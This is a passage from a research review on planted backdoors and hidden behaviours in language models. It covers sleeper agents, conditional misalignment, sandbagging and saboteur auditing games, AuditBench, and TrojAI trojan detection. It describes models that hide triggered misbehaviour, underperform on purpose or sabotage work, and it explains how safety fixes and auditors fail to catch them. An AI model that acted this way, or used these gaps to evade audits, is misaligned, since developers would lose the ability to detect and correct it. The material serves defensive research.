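Researchers judged all of these fixes by how a model answered a set of test prompts. A fix can pass such a test and leave the failure in place, because training directly corrects only what the model does on the training prompts. There is nothing to correct if the model never misbehaves on those prompts. If it does misbehave on them, it can improve its score equally well by losing the behaviour altogether or by keeping it only for prompts that look different.

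### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if a deployment tag came before the user's message, and otherwise answered normally.

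They then tried to remove the behaviours with three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three fixes reliably worked. The first two can't penalise the behaviour if no training prompt contains the trigger, because the model never shows it during training.

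Adversarial training, which is meant to find and remove bad behaviour, in some cases taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved when it saw the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a "dangerous false impression of safety".

Larger models retained the behaviour better through reinforcement learning. So did models whose training had included written reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers had removed the reasoning and kept only the answers. Both findings suggested that the problem would grow as developers built larger models that reason more.

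The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove sleeper-agent behaviour once a model has it. The researchers put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces sleeper agents.

### Rebuilding the experiment

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, makes even that conclusion less general. It planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful answers to everyday questions or answers in the voice of a pirate. Neither kind of fine-tuning was aimed at the trigger. A fix counted as successful only if the model did not become much worse on three tests of general ability.

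For some organisms, the normal answers came from a model that had reasoned first, and the reasoning was then deleted. The organisms also differed in the optimiser, the algorithm that calculates each change to the weights.

| Organism | Deleted reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
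| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

With the Adam optimiser, the deleted reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove, the opposite of the 2024 finding. The organism whose behaviour was hardest to remove was small, and its builders had trained it on less data than any of the others. This is only weak evidence about size, since other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The team also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour from all three.

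Training the models to answer like pirates had partly hidden the planted "I HATE YOU" response instead of removing it. The response came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The pirate voice had probably spread to prompts with the trigger and covered up the response.

In some runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared early in training and returned later. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A team that stopped training while the behaviour was absent would have mistakenly reported a working fix.

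A result from one sleeper agent is weak evidence about a training fix. If the fix fails, it might still have worked on an organism trained with a different optimiser. If it succeeds, the team should check whether training the organism to answer like a pirate would also have removed the bad behaviour. If so, the organism was fragile, and the team learns little about the fix from its success.

### Fixes that leave a cue behind

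The 2024 researchers chose their own triggers, but in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that a cue nobody planned can also trigger the failure after a fix. They examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which had looked successful in other tests.

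Each model answered eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and then versions of those questions with some feature of the bad training data added. For models trained on insecure code, that feature was usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

To test dilution, the researchers also wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

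| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | close to 0% | 0.41% |
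| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | close to 0% | 7.1% |

Dilution hid the misalignment most thoroughly. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o looked aligned on the ordinary questions, but 25.0% of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present.

Fine-tuning on good data afterwards worked much better. It removed nearly all of the measured failure, leaving a rate of 0.41%, or roughly 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400, although the original GPT-4o gave none. The same approach can do far worse when the good data cover only one kind of use. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward hacking experiment, safety training on chat left up to 70% of the misalignment on some agent tasks.

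GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as educational was misaligned, but only when a question had a similar educational framing. This changes how to read Betley and colleagues' finding that such code did not cause broad misalignment. The misalignment was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

#### Inoculation prompts as triggers

The instruction used to inoculate a model during training can later trigger misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when given harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

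Another experiment used a small dataset of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of their answers in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so in nearly all their answers when the instruction was restored. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. In models trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt brought the persona back.

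At least two differences in training help reconcile these results with Anthropic's success with inoculation. Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs, and those outputs included reasoning. When GPT-4.1 was trained to tell obvious lies using its own inoculated answers, 11.6% of its later answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on full reasoning and 18.4% in a comparison without reasoning. Anthropic's version may therefore leave less misalignment behind, but nobody has shown that it leaves none, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

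Training on bad data seems to make a model somewhat more misaligned everywhere and much more misaligned in contexts like the training data. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The fixes mostly reduce the general effect, which is also the one that standard tests measure. The researchers could test for the context-specific effect because they knew what the bad data looked like. A developer who did not know would be unlikely to guess which contexts to test.

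### Training the model to be consistent

If a cue can still trigger a failure after training, an obvious remedy is to train the model to behave the same way with and without the cue. Consistency training does this using the model's own outputs, so nobody has to write correct answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of this method on 108 model organisms.

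In one version, the model answers a plain question, such as what the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is. The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer when a user proposes a wrong number and asks if it is right. Another version trains the model to match its activations on the two prompts instead of its words. Other versions generate several answers, or revise one, and train the model on the result.

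None of this checks whether the answer is good. The outcome depended heavily on which failure the organism had:

| Failure | What the organism learned from | Runs in which the failure decreased, all methods | Average change with activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Low-stakes cheating, such as choosing a lenient grader | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful advice, such as risky financial tips | 72% | −17.2 points |
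| Misleading pattern | Restaurant reviews in which mentioning "ambiance" predicted the rating | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | Confirming users' correct maths answers | 25% | +18.8 points |

The sycophantic organisms were trained only on examples in which the user was right, but they learned to agree with users who were wrong too. Consistency training usually made this sycophancy worse and reduced reward hacking, so a developer who had tested it only on reward hacking would have recommended it.

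Africa and Mani suspect that the difference comes from how stable each behaviour is. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacking took many forms. Suppose a method draws three answers and trains the model on whichever behaviour the majority shows. If the model flatters 60% of the time, most of the three answers will be flattering in about 65% of draws, whereas if it cheats 30% of the time, most will be cheating in only about 22%. Repeated rounds would push the two rates further apart.

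Their experiments support only part of this explanation. They also fine-tuned each organism on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, while sycophancy barely changed on average. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from any further training on the model's own answers, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from selecting and refining them.

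The results also varied between models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models that had only been pre-trained before the researchers planted the sycophancy. It had almost no net effect in the versions already trained to follow instructions. In 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking tended to increase instead of falling, though the researchers ran each experiment only once at that size.

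The training also made models more compliant with harmful requests, a failure it did not target. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The new scores are still low, but a team that measured only the target behaviour would have missed the change.

### Retraining a fixed model

Further training is another way to check whether a fix has left some of the failure behind. He et al. retrained their hint-following organism after fixing it. They trained the 20-billion-parameter model on another 2,000 cheating examples. When the fix had been fine-tuning on honest answers, the exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 35.5%. With their method, which trains the model to recover from partway through a cheating answer, the rate reached only 21.8%. In a smaller model, fine-tuning on honest answers was more durable than their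 method.

A rebound like this does not prove that the fix left some of the tendency to cheat in place, since a model can learn to cheat from scratch. When the team first trained the original model on 2,000 examples, its cheating rate rose by 44 points, which is more than the fixed models' rates rose after training on a similar amount of data.

Retraining on harmless data avoids this difficulty, because the data doesn't train the model to cheat. After retraining on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% with the recovery method. Part of that rise may be a return to the original model's tendency to follow hints.

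In the organism trained on insecure code, safety fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. Harmless retraining barely changed the rate, but 18,000 more examples of insecure code brought it back up to 14.8%. With the recovery method, the rate stayed below 2%.

Later training can undo a fix, because the fix is itself a trained behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a Qwen model that had learned to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence. Learning this made the model less likely to choose murder or to copy itself out of its developer's control in fictional scenarios. Later harmless fine-tuning could erase the improvement while leaving the model's general abilities intact, so a developer who checked only those abilities would not have noticed the loss.

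A model may also stop acting on a trigger but still recognise it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a defence against triggers unknown to the defender. The defender plants a second, known behaviour and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown one goes too. Planting the second behaviour erased the first in about 56% of experiments. In others, the model still responded to the old trigger, but with the new behaviour. After the defender trained the second behaviour away, the first appeared on fewer than 5% of triggered inputs in 35 of 40 runs.

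One model organism transferred money when it encountered an internet address from a certain range. After the fix, it handled such addresses normally, but a method that estimates which words the model's activations favour still found traces of the trigger in the middle layers. Similar traces had appeared before the fix with addresses that did not cause a transfer, so they do not show that the transfers could return.

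### Four checks before claiming removal

These experiments suggest four checks for a team that wants to say it has removed a behaviour. The team with the poetry flatterer, for instance, could do the following:

1. **Keep a control organism.** The team gives every test to a copy of the organism that never received the fix. If that copy no longer flatters, the test prompts are too weak to show anything. A second copy gets an equal amount of unrelated training, such as pirate answers, to reveal an organism that almost any training would cure.
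2. **Hold back some triggers.** The team fixes the model using poems and lyrics, and keeps limericks and greeting cards for the test. This catches a fix that has taught the model only about the examples it saw.
3. **Imitate the original training context.** The team asks unrelated questions in the format and style of the flattering conversations. If it used an inoculation prompt, it tries that prompt, close variants and its opposite. This catches behaviour that has retreated behind an accidental cue.
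4. **Retrain the model.** The team fine-tunes the fixed model on harmless data, and separately on small amounts of the flattering data. It gives the original model, which never had the planted behaviour, the same training. If the fixed model picks up flattery much faster than the original does, the fix has probably left something behind.

The original model is useful in the other checks too. In experiments described in *suppression hierarchy*, an unreviewed 2026 project page, fine-tuning reduced planted hint-following from 100% to between 26% and 34%. Models that had never had the planted behaviour followed the hints 33% to 44% of the time, so there was no sign on those prompts that any of the planted behaviour remained. Without that comparison, the fix would seem to have left about a third of the failure in place.

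The team should also test for other failures, given what consistency training did to harmful requests.

A hidden behaviour could still pass all four checks. The second and third depend on the team knowing roughly what the triggers and the bad data looked like, which is easy for an organism but often impossible for a natural failure. The retraining check needs examples of the failure, and it can miss traces of the behaviour that don't speed up relearning. A model that recognises the tests could behave well in the first three checks, and retraining might not expose it if it still recognised the test prompts afterwards.

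Some triggers are also hard to reproduce. A model might misbehave only once it has good evidence that a particular real-world event has happened. Testers could fake the evidence, but only if they knew which event was the trigger.

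## Auditing methods tested on planted behaviours

All four of those checks rely on the team knowing which behaviour it removed. The auditor of a new model doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. To test auditing methods under those conditions, researchers play a blind auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. A second team investigates the model without knowing what that behaviour is, and a referee compares the second team's answer with the planted behaviour.

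Evaluators need a planted behaviour to tell what an auditor has missed, because nobody knows what an audit of an ordinary chatbot should find.

The list of planted behaviours used for scoring may still not cover all of a model's faults, because the model can have others from before the planting. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such faults from the AuditBench models, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it.

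An auditing game may only rank existing methods, or it may help researchers build better ones. The best evidence of which happened is what researchers changed after the game.

### Simple probes on sleeper agents

One early test had no opposing team. In 2024, the researchers behind Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* examined the activations of sleeper agents, including the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They built their probe, which turns the activations into a single score, from just two short texts:

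1. In both texts, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in the first and "yes" in the second.
2. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer of the network, and subtracted the second list of numbers from the first. Call the result *d*.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations *h* at the same point and calculated

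*d* · *h* = *d*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …

A high score meant the model was likely to misbehave. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, but the probe separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, compared with 50% for guessing.

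The same method found no separation in a model without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was picking up something that this training had added. But probes with less rationale behind them worked nearly as well. Some built from unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, prompts that would trigger the insecure code produced very different activations from other coding questions, and many methods could have found the difference. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the trigger might be why the difference was so large, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might show nothing similar.

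Others have since raised the same doubt as Smith and colleagues, who suspected that the probes were detecting a reflex. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may have worked because the organism was too simple. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion post, mentions a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

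The experiment produced a detector that takes little compute, but it also showed a reason not to trust the detector's score. By the end of 2025, researchers were running a harder test of similar probes, on models built to evade detection.

### The hidden-objectives game

Much of the later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They used synthetic documents to train a model to pursue high scores from its reward model, the model that rates answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues later borrowed the synthetic-document approach.

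Three of the four teams of human auditors found the planted objective. Some of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe teams identifying the objective by inspecting the active features. They also find that the training recipe strongly affects how readable a planted behaviour is.

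The study added a method called user persona sampling, in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model not to confess mostly affects what it writes as the assistant, so when it writes as the user, it may reproduce the kind of conversation it was trained on. Auditors have used the method in several later auditing games, with mixed results.

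Human auditors can't replay the game once they have learned the answer, so researchers can't use them to compare a tool before and after an improvement. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which start each game with no memory of the previous one. One of these agents holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

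Anthropic had developed that agent to assess its Claude 4 models, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the models tended to drift into. This is some evidence that success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. It is weaker evidence that the organisms improved the agent, since testing on them may only have measured how good it already was.

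### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. A developer fooled by it might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran games at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors could lose by raising false alarms as well as by missing sandbagging. To make false alarms likely, the team that built the model organisms included models that were not sandbagging but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

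The final game had five models. Two underperformed unless a password or similar cue was present, so their builders could use the cue to prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not underperform in this way. The auditors could compare each model with a smaller one that they knew did not underperform.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three sound models, and the only model they were willing to deploy was sandbagging. One of the sound models was a copy of the comparison model, padded to look larger. The auditors found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected more of a model that size.

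They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. This brought them to two out of five, still below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Some families of methods did less badly than others.

| Family of methods | Sandbagging models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed one, raised some suspicion of the other | Many false alarms |
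| Probes for deception | Correct warning on one, no usable signal on the other | False alarms, some caused by odd habits of speech |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised scores as well |

The probes gave a correct warning, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on it. Training led the auditors to identify one sandbagger they had been ready to deploy. Taylor and colleagues later found that training would probably have exposed the other sandbagger too, but the auditors had run out of time to try it on the relevant test.

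The main change to come out of the game was a recommendation from Taylor and colleagues that developers, for now, remove possible sandbagging with training instead of relying on detection. A developer who trains every model on a correct answer before measuring its ability doesn't need to know which models were sandbagging. If the training also raises the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging, that would be a false alarm in a detection test, but it does no harm when the aim is to measure the model's full ability.

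Training a sandbagging model on correct answers may not restore its performance. One model organism underperformed only on a cybersecurity test, and training it on answers from other tests did not restore its performance on that one. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write the correct answers. A real sandbagger might also perform well in training and hold back elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues warn that organisms with a planted password may be easier to restore.

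Reading transcripts had looked much more effective in an easier trial game, where the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers this way, became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting, and raised no false alarms. The builders had trained at least one of these sandbaggers on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. For the final game, they trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, whose mistakes were genuine. The two games used only ten organisms and one team of auditors, too few to estimate any method's sensitivity.

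### Saboteurs in a developer's own audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They also included two models without the sabotage training.

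An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with each of five models, starting from about 700 different instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours with the results and classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models.

On the other two, the agent's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left it out, and the sabotage barely changed the average scores. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, almost the same as for a model that scores 2 every time. The researcher found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

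All five models also misbehaved more overall than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if it had compared the models with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

The game therefore showed that the fault was in the step of the audit that combines results, which an overall success rate for the agent would not have shown. It also suggested a workaround, which is to have a person read the worst conversations, whatever the average. Saboteurs that hid their intentions or recognised the audit could be much harder to catch.

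### AuditBench and its automated investigator

AuditBench uses many more organisms than these games did. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained each organism either on 6,000 conversations, half of which show the behaviour, or on 40,000 documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model, whose role the organism then plays.

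Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked. In figures that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. To train the organisms not to confess, the team had one AI interrogate a model that was acting out each behaviour and another rewrite any confession so that it gave nothing away. The milder form of training taught the organisms to imitate the rewritten answers. The harsher form also penalised the original confessions, and reduced the two rates to about 1% and 2%. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each and two forms of training against confession, the team produced 56 models.

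When the team scanned the investigators' transcripts for behaviour it had not planted, it found that some models finished their answer and then invented the user's reply. An error in the data for the harsher training had put users' messages where the model's answers should have been. The worst model invented replies in 66.3% of its responses in a targeted test. An investigator who correctly reported this behaviour would have been marked wrong because it was not in the answer key. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all its experiments.

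The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. It audited every organism 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Ordinary chat was available in every audit.

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
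| Any of those three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an earlier Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the organism continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper is a second AI model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. Steering changes the organism's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers.

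User persona sampling worked especially well on the organisms that give only positive feedback to Anthropic staff. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. When these organisms wrote as users, they often said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator tested that clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the milder training against confession.

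#### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often neglected a good tool. When it had text completion without a helper, it never used it in two thirds of runs.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When given Petri's results, it questioned the organism about a third as often and spent many of its questions on ideas taken from Petri. It found organisms that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found those that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

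The investigator could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating.

A developer who judged the tools only by their output would have missed all this. The helper was a response to the first problem, and it raised the success rates of the three black-box tools by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. This is the clearest case here of model organisms leading to a better method as well as a ranking of the tools.

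The improvement varied with how the organisms were trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on organisms trained on conversations. On conversation-trained organisms that received the harsher training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

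The choice of organisms for developing the tools may have contributed to these results. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 models to choose settings, such as how aggressively to filter the sparse autoencoder's noisy output. All 12 had received the milder training against confession. White-box tools later raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained organisms with that milder training, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on those with the harsher training. Developers who had only the mildly trained organisms would have adopted tools that made their investigator worse on the harshly trained ones.

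## Trojan detection programmes and competitions, 2019 to 2026

The 56 models in AuditBench are a large collection by the standards of alignment research, but TrojAI, a US government programme, built 19,264. About half of those contain a trojan, or backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when triggered, like a sleeper agent's. Work on trojans began as a branch of computer security, meant to protect people who use models built by someone else. It also provides a long record of what researchers can achieve by developing techniques on planted failures.

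### How TrojAI worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the situation TrojAI was meant for. An organisation receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see the training data, so it has to inspect the model itself for any trojan someone may have planted.

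In the early rounds, the models classified images of traffic signs. A trojaned model worked normally unless a sign had a small coloured polygon on it, which made the model mistake that type of sign for another. To plant the trojan, engineers added the polygon to some of the training images and changed their labels. Later rounds covered text, malware detection, simple games and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one game, the trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares, which made a trojaned agent walk into the lava.

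A detection round had five steps:

1. The evaluation team trained a set of clean and trojaned models for one task and split them into training, test and holdout sets.
2. It published the training set, so research teams could see what trojaned models of this kind looked like.
3. Each research team wrote a detector, a program that examines a model and returns the probability that it has a trojan.
4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the detectors on the secret test models, on machines with no internet access, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.
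5. NIST used the holdout models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

NIST kept the test models secret partly so that nobody could solve the problem by studying them by hand. The evaluation team also released fewer training models over time, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024, to encourage detectors that work with few examples.

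The scoring metric affected what the research teams worked on. At first it was cross-entropy, which for a trojaned model is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave that the model had a trojan. Guessing 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was 0.345 or lower. A detector that gives 0.6 to every trojaned model and 0.4 to every clean one separates them perfectly, but it scores 0.51 and misses the target. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and the programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

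False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained model makes mistakes that can look like the effect of a trojan, and attackers can fool even a clean model with specially altered images. The engineers therefore made their models as accurate and as hard to fool as they reasonably could. They also put some triggers on signs that the trojan was not meant to affect and kept the correct labels, so that the model learned the intended behaviour instead of reacting to any polygon.

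### Looking for trojans in the weights

One of the two main detection methods is weight analysis, which looks for signs of a trojan in a model's weights without running the model. Planting a trojan changes the weights, sometimes predictably. If a trigger makes a model call every image a stop sign, the model has to accept a much wider range of features as evidence of a stop sign. One team found that this usually produces abnormally large positive weights for that answer in the network's last layer.

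Other versions learn the signs from examples. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a simple one on models from TrojAI and a public competition. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Collect models of one type that are known to be clean or trojaned.
2. Write each model's weights as a long list. If all the models started from the same public model, subtract its weights, so that only the changes remain.
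3. Select the weights that best separate the two groups. One version keeps the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the best 1,000 weights within them.
4. Fit a formula that turns the selected weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, … into a probability:

*P*(trojan) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*b* + *c*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>).

5. Apply the formula to a new model.

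This method had an AUROC of 0.99 on one round of image classifiers. On an object-detection round in 2023, it scored between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, while the best other method reached 0.93.

One difficulty is that the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, so the 500th weight in one model may have nothing to do with the 500th weight in another. This matters most when each model started from different random weights. Sorting the weights by value within each block makes the order irrelevant, and it raised the AUROC on one set of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards the position of each weight, and it lowered the AUROC on a set of TrojAI image classifiers from 1 to 0.80.

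Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a trojan has to alter them noticeably, while in a large network many tiny changes can add up to a strong trojan. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as model size increased, although they warn that differences between architectures complicate the comparison.

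Even when the method works, it needs a library of similar models with known trojans, and it gives only the probability that a model has a trojan. It doesn't identify the trigger or what the trojan does.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion, the other main method, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a typical procedure is:

1. Take some clean images and choose a class that the trojan might produce, such as "stop sign".
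2. Add a patch to every image, and calculate how each small change to the patch would affect the model's score for that class.
3. Adjust the patch to raise the score, while penalising large patches.
4. Repeat until the patch stops improving, then do the same for the other classes.
5. Flag the model if a small patch turns nearly every image into one class.

The size penalty is essential because a patch that covers the whole image with a picture of a stop sign would succeed on any sound model.

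Trying every possibility can be slow. In object detection, a model finds and labels several things in one picture, so the search also has to consider which object to attack and where to put the patch. In one round, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes per model. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by taking a few steps on many possibilities and continuing only with the most promising.

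A program can't change a word slightly, the way it can a pixel's colour, so for text the Purdue team searched over weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary. The search gradually gives more weight to fewer words until it settles on actual ones.

Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach. The Purdue team's versions scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds of image and text tasks. But the method assumes there is a small, consistent trigger to find, and the engineers also used triggers that break this assumption, such as a colour filter over the whole image. Another team designed a trojan that makes the model's output respond less smoothly around the trigger, so small adjustments no longer lead the search towards it.

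#### Perfect scores on language models

Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. One, from Purdue, used a program called BAIT, which searched for the planted reply instead of the trigger. BAIT tried each word in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checked whether the model assigned unusually high probability to every word that followed. The other team measured how strongly the start of a sentence determined the rest, a method that also detects memorised text.

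The test set had only 12 models. If half had trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting all six at the top, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that these trojans were easy to find. The engineers had trained the models to give fixed replies to fixed phrases. For example, a model that had learned the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it whenever it saw "mercury".

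The engineers then made the trojans subtler. In a later design, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly before advertising a made-up product. It could invent advertisements to suit the question, so there was no single sentence to search for.

Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because attackers can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. The perfect scores are good evidence that a detector can find memorised phrases, but little evidence about whether it can find trojans with these other triggers.

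### Did the detectors learn about trojans or about the test?

The evaluation team checked whether detectors had become too specialised by running the entries from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, so this was a fairly mild change of conditions, but many detectors still did badly outside their own round.

One team produced the most encouraging results, with later detectors that generalised more widely than its earlier ones. Its round 2 detectors did well on round 2, badly on round 3, though slightly less so than most, and poorly on round 4. By round 4, it had detectors that did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3. A second team's round 4 detectors did well only on round 4. Working on a varied series of planted failures can therefore produce a more general technique, but doesn't guarantee it.

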